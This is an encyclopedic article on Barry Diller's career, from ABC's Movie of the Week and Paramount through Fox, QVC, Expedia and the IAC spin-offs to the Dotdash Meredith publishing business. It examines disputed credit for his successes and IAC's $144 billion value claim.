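# Barry Diller's career, from ABC and Paramount to IAC and the debate over generative AI

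## Television and film: ABC, Paramount and the Fox network, 1964–1992

Barry Diller, born in San Francisco in 1942, is an American media executive who has run two film studios, started a television network and built a large group of internet businesses. He began in the mailroom of the William Morris talent agency in 1961 and moved to ABC in the mid-1960s. He was chairman of Paramount Pictures from 1974 to 1984, then headed Twentieth Century Fox until 1992, launching the Fox network in 1986. He ran the shopping channel QVC from 1992 to 1994. In August 1995 he took charge of Silver King Communications, a group of television stations, which he turned into the holding company IAC through mergers and several name changes. He was IAC's chief executive until 2010 and remains its chairman, and he has chaired the travel company Expedia since 2005. IAC changed its legal name to People Incorporated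 on June 4, 2026.

When Diller started out, three networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, supplied most of what Americans watched in the evening. A network paid for programs, sold national advertising in them and sent them to local stations. It owned a few of those stations, in the largest cities. The rest were affiliates, which had other owners and carried the network's schedule under contract. Stations without such a contract were called independents and filled their hours with reruns and old films. A film studio financed movies and distributed them to theaters, then rented them to television for additional income. Studios also made series for the networks, so a company like Paramount competed with its own customers for evening audiences.

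### ABC and the Movie of the Week

Diller dropped out of the University of California, Los Angeles, within weeks, and got the William Morris job as a favor from the entertainer Danny Thomas, a close friend's father. He did not want to be an agent. He told Kawasaki in *From Hollywood to High Tech* that he neglected the mail for three years to read through the agency's file room, which had hundreds of cabinets. The Elvis Presley papers alone stood about six feet high and took him a week and a half to read, according to *Barry Diller*, an admiring 1994 tribute from the Television Academy. He was interested in the reasoning behind each deal.

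Leonard Goldberg, ABC's head of programming, met Diller through Thomas's daughter Marlo and hired him as an assistant. Some biographies date the hiring to 1964, but the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Barry Diller* and CNN's *Barry Diller Fast Facts* both give 1966. The later date fits what Goldberg, who was born in 1934, told Dawes (2017) in *Leonard Goldberg*, that he was 32 at the time.

Diller was soon buying the rights to show studio films on ABC, then a distant third among the networks. The studios charged high prices because they saw television as a threat to ticket sales, and the packages he negotiated cost tens of millions of dollars. One of the sellers was Charles Bluhdorn, whose conglomerate Gulf & Western owned Paramount. Splice Today's *Tales of the Diller Killer* (2025) traces Bluhdorn's respect for Diller to this period, when Diller resisted a terrible slate of films that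 Bluhdorn was trying to unload on the network.

A network could avoid the studios' prices by commissioning its own films, as NBC had already done. Pendleton's *Movies for Television* identifies NBC's *See How They Run*, in 1964, as the first made-for-television film to air, and from 1966 NBC ran a series of two-hour films made with Universal. ABC's *Movie of the Week*, which began on September 23, 1969, used shorter films. Each filled a 90-minute slot, with 71 to 74 minutes of story and the rest advertising, and cost about $350,000, less than half of what NBC was spending.

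Goldberg told Dawes that he and Diller kept costs down with 15-day shoots, capped salaries and flat fees, so that nobody had to haggle over each film. Pendleton puts the shoots at ten or eleven days and the top budget at $450,000. At $350,000 apiece, the 25 films of the first season cost just under $9 million. This can be compared only roughly with the cost of renting theatrical films, because a rental package covered many titles. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, the television films often drew better ratings than theatrical ones. The shorter slot also let ABC start its film at 8:30, half an hour before rival networks' movies, and keep the hour from 10:00 free for a series.

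The ratings below give the percentage of homes with a television that tuned in, with each night's rank among all programs.

| Season | Films | Rating and rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–70 | 25 | 20.9 (22nd) |
| 1970–71 | 25 | 25.1 (6th) |
| 1971–72 | 44 | 25.5 (5th) |
| 1972–73 | 47 | Tuesday 21.4 (17th), Wednesday 20.0 (22nd) |
| 1973–74 | 70 | Tuesday 21.0 (21st), Wednesday 17.2 (48th), Saturday 12.9 (72nd) |
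| 1974–75 | 43 | Tuesday 17.6 (47th), Wednesday 18.7 (38th) |

The best-known films date from the third season. *Brian's Song* (1971), about the friendship between a Black football player and a white teammate who dies of cancer, won five Emmys. *Duel* (1971) was Steven Spielberg's first feature-length film. According to *Book excerpt*, from Diller's 2025 memoir *Who Knew*, the vampire story *The Night Stalker*, set in Las Vegas, drew about 50 million people in January 1972, a record for the series. Other films took up subjects that television series avoided, such as homosexuality, drugs and the return of a Vietnam veteran.

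ABC then made too many of these films, increasing the number to 70 on three nights a week in 1973–74, when Diller was in charge of all prime-time programming. He left in 1974, and the series ended the following May, in a season when ABC's ratings collapsed. Analysts partly blamed the network's dependence on these films, a growing number of which were remakes or pilots (trial episodes for a possible series).

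The origin of the *Movie of the Week* is disputed. In Diller's account, given in Graham Bensinger's *Barry Diller*, a set of interview summaries, he was 24 when he proposed original films. His colleagues considered it folly, but ABC's chairman, Leonard Goldenson, unexpectedly backed him. Goldberg said he had grown bored with pitches for series and worked out the format with Diller. The producer Roy Huggins, who created *The Fugitive*, claimed the idea as his own. By his account, he had noticed that many older films ran under 90 minutes and did not need a two-hour slot. NBC and CBS turned down his plan for 90-minute television films, but *Variety* made it a cover story on March 21, 1968, and ABC executives who read it contacted him. Huggins was under contract to Universal, which wanted a bigger budget and the exclusive right to make all of ABC's television films. ABC went ahead without him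 and gave him several of the films to produce. In an interview thirty years later, summarized in the Television Academy's *Roy Huggins*, he was still accusing others of stealing the idea.

Huggins seems to have the better claim to the 90-minute format. His proposal appeared in a trade paper well before the series began, whereas the account of Diller pitching the idea at 24, which would have been in 1966, rests on Diller's own word. Memories of these years are unreliable. Goldberg remembered *Brian's Song* as a magazine article that made him weep on a plane and that he sent to Diller's house by car; Diller remembers a finished script. But someone still had to commission a film nearly every week at a price the studios disliked, and Pendleton describes the team that did this as Diller's. CNN credits Diller with popularizing the television film, which is about right, although it also credits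 him on the same page with creating the series.

### Paramount, 1974–1984

By his own count, Diller had by then turned down Bluhdorn's offers of film jobs more than 30 times. In 1974 Bluhdorn offered him the chairmanship of Paramount. Diller was 32 and had worked only in television, and his appointment shocked Hollywood (Masters, 2000, *It All Began at Paramount*). For two years the skeptics looked right. Diller has since described the studio's releases from that time as "one dog movie after the other." He told Bluhdorn to fire him, but Bluhdorn refused.

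In 1976 Diller brought in Michael Eisner, a colleague and rival from ABC, as president of the studio. Diller dates Paramount's recovery from *Looking for Mr. Goodbar* and *Saturday Night Fever*, both released in 1977, and *Grease*, released in 1978. According to Masters, Diller gave the manuscript of the novel *Looking for Mr. Goodbar* to a new assistant, Jeffrey Katzenberg, who could not see how to film a story told inside a woman's mind but supposed that women would be interested. Diller told him never to guess what other people might like. Katzenberg's job, he said, was to find stories that he loved himself and hope that millions of others agreed.

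Diller had run the *Movie of the Week* on the same principle, and in the memoir he extends it from films to business decisions: "Data can tell you what has happened, not what can or will happen." The rule is hard to test from the hits alone, because Diller also passed up *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, and Paramount's failures in his time included *Popeye* and *Ragtime*.

Masters gives figures for some of Paramount's films. *Meatballs* (1979), a comedy that the studio bought from outside, cost about $1.5 million to make and grossed $43 million. The first *Star Trek* film, released the same year, went far over budget, to more than $40 million, and grossed $82 million. *48 Hrs.* (1982) grossed over $77 million, and *Terms of Endearment* (1983) grossed $108 million and won five Oscars. *Mommie Dearest* lost more than $4 million, and *Partners* lost $6 million. Theaters keep a large part of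 the ticket money, so a film's profit is far below its gross. *Star Trek* therefore earned much less at first than its $82 million suggests, and its value lay in the sequels and television series that followed. The losses were small compared with the hits, partly because the studio was stingy. Diller and Eisner tried to avoid the ready-made packages of script, director and stars that talent agencies sold at high prices.

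Credit for individual films must be shared. Eisner championed *Raiders of the Lost Ark* (1981), while *Reds*, Warren Beatty's long film about the journalist John Reed, was Diller's sort of project. Neither man had much faith in *Terms of Endearment*. They refused its director, James L. Brooks, the $11 million he asked for, and he had to find some of the money elsewhere. Diller contributed more through his method, which he called a system of advocacy. Executives fought for what they wanted to make, and he argued loudly against them almost every day. In an internal paper of January 1982, Eisner wrote that Paramount had been first or second among the studios for five years. Eisner later ran Disney, and Katzenberg ran its film studio. The press called them and others Diller had trained the "Killer Dillers."

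Paramount did as well in television, with *Laverne & Shirley* (1976), *Taxi* (1978), and *Family Ties* and *Cheers* (both 1982). But ABC, CBS and NBC decided which series to order and when to show them, and Diller said in 1983 that catering to their demands "just wore us down." He wanted to put Paramount's programs on the air himself. A 1977 plan for a fourth network, the Paramount Television Service, had ended before its first broadcast; the Museum of Broadcast Communications says Gulf & Western blocked it. In 1983 he still hoped for a "mini-network" of independent stations. Paramount also took a share in a cable channel, USA Network, which one of Diller's own companies acquired in 1998.

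Bluhdorn died in February 1983. Gulf & Western was a sprawling conglomerate that had earned only $169 million on revenue of $5.3 billion the year before, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. Bluhdorn's successor, Martin Davis, began selling its industrial businesses. At first Davis enlarged Diller's job, adding the publisher Simon & Schuster, Madison Square Garden and Sega's video games, but the two men soon fell out over control and money. "Barry is not going to work for anybody," Davis said, as quoted in Masters. Diller was earning $2.5 million a year, more than four times what Davis had made in 1983, and he and Eisner together took 57 percent of the studio's bonus pool. Davis wanted Eisner fired. Diller refused, but came to resent Eisner as well for the trouble.

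On September 10, 1984, with his contract about to run out, Diller announced that he was leaving for Fox. Vanity Fair's *Why Hollywood Hates Martin Davis* has Davis letting him go; Diller tells it as an escape. Neither had pressed very hard for a new contract, so both may be true. (In the 1990s Diller bid for Paramount himself, and lost.)

### Fox, 1984–1992

Fox offered $3 million a year and a stake in the company's growth, which Masters calls the richest deal in Hollywood up to then. The owner was Marvin Davis, a Texas oilman unrelated to Martin Davis. Diller told Kawasaki that his agreement with Marvin Davis required them to speak only once a year and barred Davis from talking to anyone else at the company. Diller had not expected the studio to be close to bankruptcy or Davis to refuse to put money into it. He says Davis recruited him "fraudulently." Looking for capital, he turned to Rupert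 Murdoch, whose News Corporation had until then mainly published newspapers.

News Corporation paid $255 million for half of the studio's parent company in March 1985 and agreed in December to buy the rest for $325 million. In May 1985, Murdoch also agreed to buy Metromedia's television stations, which made a fourth network practical. One station went to another buyer, leaving him six independent stations in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Dallas, Houston and Washington that together reached 22 percent of American households. Anyone else starting a network would have had to persuade an affiliate in each of those cities to take the risk. Murdoch needed only the approval of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters and approved the purchase in March 1986. The Record, a New Jersey newspaper, put the cost of the studio and stations together at almost $2 billion,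 but another reported figure is $2.55 billion for the stations alone.

The same newspaper wrote around the launch that Murdoch owned the pieces and held the power, while Diller had the job of making a network out of them. Diller had wanted a fourth network since the 1970s but had never had the money. In the Bensinger interview, he said Murdoch took five minutes to agree to stake his company on one. Diller first hired Jamie Kellner to run the network from day to day, and Kellner was president and chief operating officer until 1993. Garth Ancier was in charge of programs. Diller had also hoped to hire Grant Tinker, the departing chairman of NBC, who declined. The network was about to go on the air in prime time as FBC when, according to Ancier, the advertising man Jay Chiat suggested using the film studio's name instead.

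The older networks dismissed Fox, with reason. Earlier attempts at a fourth network had failed, and outside its own cities Fox had to rely mostly on UHF stations, whose higher frequencies gave a weaker signal. EBSCO's *FOX network* concludes that the older networks misjudged a changing market, but for three years they seemed about right. Fox opened on October 9, 1986 with only one program, a late-night talk show hosted by the comedian Joan Rivers. The show started well but faded quickly and lost its host within months. Some stations had joined Fox only on the condition that they did not have to carry it.

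Fox began prime-time programming on Sunday, April 5, 1987, with *Married... with Children* and *The Tracey Ullman Show*. It aired each show's first episode three times that evening so that, Kellner explained, people could try them without missing the other networks' hits. Saturday programming followed in July, and most of its first shows were soon gone. In 1988 stations in Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon, dropped Fox because its programs were hurting the rest of their schedules. The network did not add a third night, Monday, until the fall of 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *The Struggle to Out-FOX TV’s Big 3 Continues* describes Diller meeting with 20 of his staff shortly before this expansion. Most were around 30, and he admitted that most were in over their heads.

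Slow growth also had a legal advantage. The FCC's financial interest and syndication rules restricted networks' ability to own a share in the programs they showed and to sell the reruns. But the rules applied only to companies that supplied more than a set number of hours of programming, and Fox stayed just under it, so the law treated it as a large group of stations. This helped Fox more than it would have helped most newcomers, because Fox had a studio and could own a series, broadcast it and then sell the reruns to other stations. The FCC had limited each owner to five stations when DuMont was the fourth network in the 1940s and 1950s, but by 1986 it allowed more. *Deregulation, Integration and a New Era of Media Conglomerates* (Perren, 2004) places Fox within a realignment of the whole film and television business that began in 1985. The Museum of Broadcast Communications credits Diller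 with a large part in getting the syndication rules abolished. By 2003, when he had left television and was worried about media concentration, he was calling for the rules to be restored.

Fox established itself with programs that ABC, CBS or NBC would have been unlikely to order. *Married... with Children*, a comedy about a quarrelsome family with little money, ran for 11 seasons. Its audience rose substantially after Terry Rakolta, a Michigan homemaker, organized a boycott against its sexual humor in 1989. In his memoir, quoted by VideoAge International, Diller wrote, "We learned not to program in the mainstream." Fox probably did learn this from experience, since much of its first schedule had failed.

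*The Simpsons* began as short cartoons on *The Tracey Ullman Show*. Networks usually tested a new series with a pilot or a few episodes, but each episode of *The Simpsons* took six months to make, so waiting for ratings before ordering more would have interrupted the series for half a year. Diller therefore ordered 13 episodes at once. He says he thought of the show as characters and a story, never as animation, and he also turned down Steve Jobs's offer of Pixar because he "just didn't get animation." *The Simpsons* premiered as a series in the 1989–90 season, tied for 29th in the ratings and was the first Fox program to reach the top 30.

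By the time Diller left, the Fox network could compete with the other three. The most often repeated profit figure comes from one of his own speeches. He said that the owner of CBS would not have given "a plugged nickel" for Fox, and that two years later Fox made $70 million while CBS lost a couple of hundred million. In the Bensinger interview, Diller credits the box office of *Home Alone*, a 1990 Fox film, with saving News Corporation from collapse.

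Diller announced his departure from Fox on February 24, 1992, three weeks after his fiftieth birthday. No other executive then ran both a film studio and a television network. He controlled Fox so tightly that Chris Albrecht, a producer at HBO, told Du Brow (1992) that selling a show there meant pleasing one person. But Murdoch owned the company. Diller had made his reputation at ABC, at Bluhdorn's Paramount and at Fox with other people's money, and at Paramount he had seen how little a good record protected him once control of the company changed. He said he wanted to "own my own store." Du Brow reported speculation that he would try to buy NBC or CBS. In December he invested $25 million in QVC.

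## From QVC to IAC and Expedia: buying, controlling and spinning off companies

### QVC and the fight for Paramount

QVC, in West Chester, Pennsylvania, sold merchandise on cable television to viewers who ordered by telephone. Diller had never heard of it until 1992, when the designer Diane von Furstenberg asked him to visit and judge whether she should sell her clothes there. On the set he noticed a small monitor that showed incoming calls as vertical lines, which rose during a sales pitch and sank when it ended. At ABC, Paramount and Fox he had used screens only to tell stories. "Screens can interact with consumers," he wrote of the visit in *Barry Diller admits he underestimated Steve Jobs* (2025), another excerpt from his memoir, though he admits that he had no clear idea what to do about it. Reporting from the time partly supports his account. By December 1992 the press was reporting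 that he wanted to turn QVC into an online service for entertainment and shopping.

Diller paid $30 a share for 840,000 shares, less than 3 percent of QVC. He bought half from its founder, Joseph Segel, and Segel's wife in December 1992, and half the next month from Liberty Media, an affiliate of the cable operator TCI. QVC gave him another 160,000 shares and options to buy 6 million more. The rest of his power came from a voting pact with Liberty and a second cable company, Comcast, which together held about 53 percent. Comcast's *Amend. No. 1 to SC 14D-1* (1994), a securities filing, says that each of the three named an equal number of directors and that they voted as a block on other questions, with any two able to bind the third. Diller became chairman and chief executive in January 1993. The pact put him in charge and let him break ties between Comcast and Liberty, but it did not give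 him full control because they could outvote him.

Within months he was trying to use QVC to buy something larger. In July 1993 QVC proposed a merger with its main competitor, the Home Shopping Network (HSN), which Liberty already controlled. That plan lapsed in November. By then Diller was bidding for Paramount, which Martin Davis still ran. Davis had told him over lunch in July that the company was not for sale. On September 12 Davis agreed to merge it into Viacom, the owner of MTV and Nickelodeon. Sumner Redstone, Viacom's controlling shareholder, said only a "nuclear attack" could break the deal. On September 20 QVC offered about $80 a share in cash and stock, over $10 more than Viacom had offered.

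Paramount's directors had agreed to three terms that made a rival bid difficult. They promised not to negotiate with other bidders except in narrow circumstances. If the merger failed because of a competing deal, Paramount would owe Viacom $100 million. Viacom would also gain an option on 23.7 million new Paramount shares at $69.14 each, and could demand the profit in cash instead of buying the shares. At $90 a share, which QVC was offering by November, the profit was $20.86 a share, or about $494 million. Each dollar per share that QVC added to its bid raised the amount Paramount would owe Viacom by almost $24 million.

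QVC sued in Delaware, where Paramount was incorporated. A judge blocked the option and the other defenses on November 24, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the order on December 9. Chief Justice Veasey (1994) gave the reasons two months later in *Paramount Communications v. QVC Network*. Thousands of unconnected investors owned Paramount, so no one controlled it. The merger would give Redstone control, and the other shareholders would have no later chance to charge a buyer extra for it. The directors therefore had a duty to seek the best value reasonably available. The court rejected their argument that this duty arose only when a sale would break up the company. It also held that directors cannot sign away their duties, which made the option and the promise not to negotiate unenforceable.

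Before this ruling, directors could plausibly claim that a long-term strategy justified choosing the lower bid. Paramount had lost a case of that kind in 1990, when it tried to buy Time Inc. and the court let Time choose Warner instead. Open Casebook's *Paramount Communications, Inc. v. QVC Network, Inc*, a law-school text, ranks the 1993 decision as very important in the development of this area of law. The ruling is sometimes misreported. *Paramount Deal* (Bates, 1994) says the court voided the $100 million fee, but the lower court had left the fee in place and the Supreme Court affirmed that order.

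The decision got Diller an auction. On December 22, Paramount's board switched its support from Viacom's $9.6 billion bid to QVC's $10 billion bid, according to the Deseret News (1993). Viacom then arranged a merger with Blockbuster, the video-rental chain, which gave it the money to bid again. In the last round, on February 1, 1994, Viacom offered $107 a share in cash for just over half of Paramount, according to Viacom's *Fourth Supplement to the Offer to Purchase* (1994). QVC offered $104, or about $185 million less cash in total. Both companies offered their own securities for the remaining shares, and Viacom added protection in case its stock did badly.

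QVC's package was still worth hundreds of millions more than Viacom's on paper, by one newspaper's estimate. But professional traders had bought about half of Paramount's stock by then, and they had good reason to prefer the offer with more cash and less risk. Diller's side suggested that BellSouth, QVC's largest backer, might support QVC's share price by buying stock after the merger. According to Bates, this backfired when Viacom called it a breach of the bidding rules, there was talk of a federal investigation, and Diller had to promise that his bid would not change. Holders of 74.6 percent of the shares accepted Viacom's offer, the Roanoke Times reported. "They won. We lost. Next," Diller wrote. QVC had spent $34.8 million on the attempt.

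In the summer of 1994, Diller next negotiated a merger with CBS that would have put him in charge of the network. He left Comcast's president, Brian Roberts, out of the talks, although federal limits on owning both a network and cable systems would have reduced Comcast to a minor role. Comcast responded by bidding for QVC, which ended the merger plan. Liberty, Diller's other partner, joined the bid, and in August QVC agreed to sell to them for $46 a share.

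Diller stood to make about $100 million, mostly on his options. Peter Siris, an analyst at UBS Securities, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Media World in Motion* that Diller had "done very little to impact the core business of QVC." That looks fair, since the stock had risen from the low $30s to over $70 on hopes for interactive television and then fallen all the way back, and three merger attempts had failed. Under his successor, Doug Briggs, QVC's revenue rose from $1.5 billion in 1994 to $5.7 billion, according to Next TV's *QVC CEO Briggs the Retiring Type*.

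Sources differ on when Diller left QVC. The Los Angeles Times' *Liberty Media Move May Force QVC Sale* says he ran the company until 1994, while some biographies give 1995. The sale of QVC probably explains the difference. Diller agreed to it in August 1994, but the offer to shareholders did not close until February 9, 1995, according to Comcast's *Amendment No. 18 to Schedule 14D-1* (1995).

### Silver King, HSN and USA Networks

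Diller bought into Silver King in August 1995, when it had about $40 million in sales, according to the *Letter from Barry Diller to IAC Shareholders* (2026). HSN had set up the company in 1986 to buy local television stations that would carry the shopping channel to homes without cable, and had spun it off in 1992. The stations mostly showed HSN, but they were in large cities, and Diller reportedly hoped to build another network on them, as he had with Murdoch's stations at Fox.

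Liberty backed him again. It held a large stake in HSN, but its parent, TCI, was a cable operator, and federal rules restricted cable operators' control of television stations. Diller faced no such restriction, so Liberty gave him the right to vote its shares as well as his own, an arrangement that suited both of them until 2008. The Los Angeles Times' *Diller Expected to Take Over Cable Firm* (November 1995) reported that Liberty would exchange its 41 percent of HSN for an interest in Silver King.

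The company then grew mainly by issuing shares:

- In December 1996 Silver King paid $1.3 billion in stock for 80 percent of HSN and took its name. It also bought Savoy Pictures, a failed film studio with four television stations, for $210 million in stock.
- In 1997 and 1998 it acquired Ticketmaster, which sold concert and sports tickets by telephone and was beginning to sell them online.
- In February 1998 it bought USA Network, the Sci-Fi Channel and Universal's American television production business from the drinks company Seagram for $4.1 billion. Seagram's Universal kept an interest of about 45 percent, and the company became USA Networks.

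HSN gave Diller a steady business taking orders and shipping goods. With USA Network he also had a large cable audience, much of it for professional wrestling. He kept wrestling on the air when some of the channel's executives wanted to drop it.

The local stations did worse. Diller planned to replace HSN on them, one city at a time, with programs about that city. He started in 1998 with WAMI in Miami Beach, which showed local news, sports and talk shows and was meant to test programs for the other stations. Instead of running cheap reruns, WAMI had to pay for original shows in a city with few experienced producers and performers, and recover the money from one local audience, which turned out to be small. Some shows moved to Los Angeles and did no better there. In 2001 the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision bought the 13 stations for about $1.1 billion, after Diller had rejected an offer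 from Disney. Diller got a good price despite the failure of his local programming because channels in large cities were scarce.

Diller's USA Networks sold most of its remaining television business to Vivendi, a French company that had taken over Seagram and, with it, Seagram's stake in USA Networks. The companies announced the sale in December 2001, valued it at about $10.3 billion and completed it in May 2002. Vivendi made much of the payment by returning USA Networks shares, so the cash portion was far below $10 billion. Diller ran the combined entertainment business for Vivendi for about a year. USA Networks kept HSN, Ticketmaster and a growing group of websites, and dropped "Networks" from its name.

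### Expedia

Microsoft launched Expedia in 1996 as a website where people could book their own flights and hotels, and sold a minority stake to the public in 1999. Travel agents traditionally earned commissions from airlines and hotels. Expedia did too, but it made more on hotels by negotiating a low rate for a room, setting its own price and charging the customer in advance. It paid the hotel only after the stay and could use the money until then. IAC already used this method at Hotel Reservations Network, later Hotels.com, which it had bought for $149 million in 1999.

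In July 2001 IAC agreed to buy control of Expedia, including Microsoft's stake, in a deal worth about $1.5 billion. The September 11 attacks sharply reduced demand for flights and hotels before the purchase closed, but Diller went ahead with it in February 2002. The following year IAC bought out the other shareholders with stock worth more than $3 billion, about twice the price of the first purchase for a much smaller part of the company.

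IAC combined Expedia with Hotels.com, the discount site Hotwire and the review site Tripadvisor, and spun the group off in August 2005. IAC's shareholders received shares in the new Expedia, so they initially owned the same businesses through two stocks instead of one. Diller chaired both companies. Dara Khosrowshahi, who had worked for him since the 1990s, ran Expedia until he left for Uber in 2017. Expedia's annual revenue rose from $2.1 billion to about $10 billion during his tenure.

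Khosrowshahi's successor, Mark Okerstrom, lasted two years. In November 2019 Expedia reported weak results, partly because Google was sending it fewer free visitors, and the shares fell by more than a quarter in a day. On December 4 Okerstrom and the chief financial officer, Alan Pickerill, resigned at the board's request. Diller said the board, which included OpenAI's Sam Altman, disagreed with them about Expedia's prospects and about a reorganization that had distracted the company. Diller and the vice chairman, Peter Kern, began running Expedia day to day. Diller called it bloated, and in February 2020 it announced 3,000 job cuts.

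Then the pandemic stopped most travel. Charging customers early had supplied Expedia with cash for years, but now it had to refund canceled trips while almost no new bookings came in. The job cuts had begun before the company knew how much it would need the savings. In April it raised $3.2 billion, including $1.2 billion from the investment firms Apollo and Silver Lake, and made Kern chief executive. Revenue fell from $12.1 billion in 2019 to $5.2 billion in 2020, and it lost $2.6 billion that year. By 2023 revenue was higher than before the pandemic. It is hard to know how much the change of management contributed, since demand for travel recovered everywhere.

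### The spin-offs

Expedia became the model for what IAC did with its other businesses. IAC would buy or start a company, sometimes sell a minority of the shares to the public, and distribute the rest to its own shareholders once the business was large enough to stand alone. Unlike a sale, a spin-off brings in little or no money, but under American law it can usually avoid tax on the gain. It also lets investors price each business separately. In the 2026 letter, Diller writes that he came to believe running so many unrelated companies together "wasn't the optimum method," and describes IAC as "a sort of anti-conglomerate."

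| Year | Company | Business | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Expedia | Travel booking | Independent; Diller is chairman |
| 2008 | HSN | Television shopping | Bought by QVC's owner in 2017 |
| 2008 | Ticketmaster | Tickets | Merged with Live Nation in 2010 |
| 2008 | Interval | Timeshare exchange | Bought by Marriott Vacations in 2018 |
| 2008 | Tree.com | Loan comparison | Independent, as LendingTree |
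| 2011 | Tripadvisor | Travel reviews | Spun off by Expedia, not IAC |
| 2020 | Match Group | Dating, including Tinder | Independent |
| 2021 | Vimeo | Online video | Sold for $1.38 billion in 2025 |
| 2025 | Angi | Finding home repairers | Independent |

Match was the most valuable of these for a time. IAC acquired Match.com in 1999, and Tinder came out of a business incubator that IAC backed. Match went public in 2015, and IAC distributed its majority stake in 2020. HSN did much worse. By 2026, television shopping, which had given Diller his idea about screens, was one of the weakest businesses he had owned. HSN had ended up in the same company as QVC, and that company, QVC Group, emerged from bankruptcy in August 2026 after reducing its debt by more than $5 billion (QVC Group, 2026).

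### Control through super-voting shares

Diller could buy and split up companies this freely because other shareholders could seldom stop him. His power at QVC had depended on a contract with two partners, but at IAC it came to depend on super-voting shares, which carry several votes each. Such shares gave Liberty more than 70 percent of the votes at HSN in 1993, though it owned about 40 percent of the shares.

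In early 2024 IAC had about 80.4 million ordinary shares, with one vote each, and 5.8 million Class B shares, with ten votes each. Diller and his family held all of the Class B shares.

- Class B votes: 5.8 million × 10 = 58 million
- All votes: 58 million + 80.4 million = 138.4 million
- Class B share of the votes: 58 ÷ 138.4 = about 42 percent
- Class B share of the company: 5.8 ÷ 86.2 = about 7 percent

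Forty-two percent is short of a majority, but many shareholders do not vote, and an opponent would need nearly all of the other votes cast. The percentage also rises when the company buys back ordinary shares. If IAC retired 10 million of them, the same Class B shares would carry about 45 percent of the votes, without Diller spending anything. IAC lists this concentration of voting power among the risks to investors in the announcement that accompanied the 2026 letter.

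The best-known court challenge came from Liberty. By 2007 it owned about 30 percent of IAC's shares and, through Class B stock, about 62 percent of the votes, which Diller still cast on its behalf. He planned to use those votes to spin off four companies with one vote per share. Liberty would have kept its 30 percent of each company but lost its majority of the votes. It objected that Diller needed its consent, and tried to remove him and six other directors. In March 2008 Stephen Lamb, a judge in Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruled for Diller because Liberty had given him the right to vote the shares and the contract did not entitle it to veto the plan.

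The spin-offs went ahead that August. Liberty left in 2010, exchanging its IAC stock for $220 million in cash and two small internet businesses. On the same day, Diller stepped down as chief executive but stayed on as chairman. The ruling was based on one contract, so it did not decide whether super-voting shares are fair to other shareholders. The opinion Diller had won against Paramount is awkward for him on that question, because Veasey warned in it that, under a majority shareholder, other investors' votes are "likely to become mere formalities" unless something protects them. Diller's 42 percent is not a majority, but it is close enough for the warning to apply.

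### The $144 billion claim

In the April 2026 letter announcing IAC's new name, Diller wrote that three decades of this activity had created "over $144 billion of value at peak equity prices." The figure is the sum of each company's value at its highest share price. Those peaks came in different years, so the companies were never worth $144 billion together at any one time.

Two of the companies show how much this can matter. Match was worth about $50 billion at its peak in 2021 and less than $10 billion at the end of 2025. Vimeo was worth roughly $8 billion soon after its spin-off and was sold for $1.38 billion four years later. If the total includes both, as it presumably does, they account for about $58 billion of it, and more than $46 billion of that was gone by the end of 2025. The total also leaves out costs. IAC spent about $5 billion in cash and securities on Expedia alone, and a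 fair measure of value created would subtract that, along with what shareholders could have earned in an index fund.

Even the number of companies is uncertain. Diller counts 11 spin-offs in the letter, but the standard description of IAC printed below it gives the number as 10. The table above has eight that IAC spun off itself, and Tripadvisor brings the total to nine. A total of 10 or 11 must include something else, perhaps IAC itself or businesses such as Hotels.com that sold shares to the public while IAC still controlled them. The letter doesn't list the companies or show how the total value was calculated. Diller did build or buy several companies that became worth billions, and Expedia still is, but the $144 billion figure adds together the companies' peak values and is a poor measure of what an IAC shareholder earned.

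## Publishing: About.com, Meredith and the loss of search traffic

The spin-offs left IAC with one large operating business, a publisher of magazines and of websites about food, health, money and the home. Most of its online readers used to come from Google, which was a cheap way to find an audience as long as that traffic continued.

### From search query to advertisement

Google collects web pages in advance with a crawler, a program that visits sites automatically. When someone asks how long to roast a chicken, Google lists the pages it ranks as most useful. An advice site pays nothing for an ordinary listing. If the reader clicks on it, the site records a visit, also called a session. While the page loads, programmatic advertising software offers its ad spaces to many advertisers at once and displays the winning bidders' ads. The site's staff also sell space directly, and the site may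 earn a commission if the reader follows a link to a shop and buys a roasting pan.

Advertisers commonly pay a set rate for every thousand times an ad is shown. At an average of $8 per thousand, a reader who opens two pages with six ads each earns the publisher just under ten cents. An article costs the same to write whether a thousand people read it or a million, and it stays useful for years, so a high position in Google's results can make it very profitable. When Google sends fewer readers, income falls but most of the costs remain.

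### Ask.com and About.com

IAC first tried to own a search engine, buying Ask Jeeves (later Ask.com) in 2005 for about $1.85 billion in stock. Ask.com never seriously threatened Google, and in 2010 it stopped developing its own search technology. After that, IAC's search business relied largely on ads that Google supplied in return for a share of the revenue.

In 2026 Google refused to renew the contract on the old terms. MarketBeat quotes Christopher Halpin, then IAC's finance chief, as saying IAC could not "confidently operate the business profitably" on the new ones. The contract expired on April 30, after a one-month extension, and IAC closed the search business. Severance and written-off software cost $7 million. The company kept the Ask.com address and is considering how to make money from it.

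About.com was a better purchase. IAC bought it in 2012 for $300 million from The New York Times Company, which had paid $410 million seven years earlier. The site's freelance guides wrote about almost everything, and its traffic had fallen after Google changed how it ranked pages in 2011.

Neil Vogel became About.com's chief executive in 2013 and eventually broke the site up. Readers had little reason to trust one site on both diabetes and kitchen tiles, and advertisers in each field wanted a specialist audience. Vogel's team moved the health articles to Verywell and the home articles to The Spruce, and created other sites for subjects such as personal finance and technology. In 2017 the company became Dotdash. According to Axios' *IAC's Dotdash to acquire Meredith's National Media Group for $2.7 billion*, the company spent tens of millions of dollars on new content and bought established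 sites, including Serious Eats and Brides.

IAC (2021) announced that by October 2021 Dotdash had 14 brands, about 100 million monthly readers and 17 consecutive quarters of double-digit revenue growth. Axios valued Dotdash at around $2 billion. Even allowing for the money IAC had added, this was an excellent return on a site the Times had sold at a loss.

### Meredith

IAC announced those figures along with a much larger purchase, of Meredith, which published People, Better Homes & Gardens, Allrecipes and about 40 other titles. IAC agreed to pay $42.18 a share in cash, or $2.7 billion including debt, and completed the deal on December 1, 2021. The merged publisher, Dotdash Meredith, was to borrow about $1.6 billion of the money. Meredith's television stations went to another buyer.

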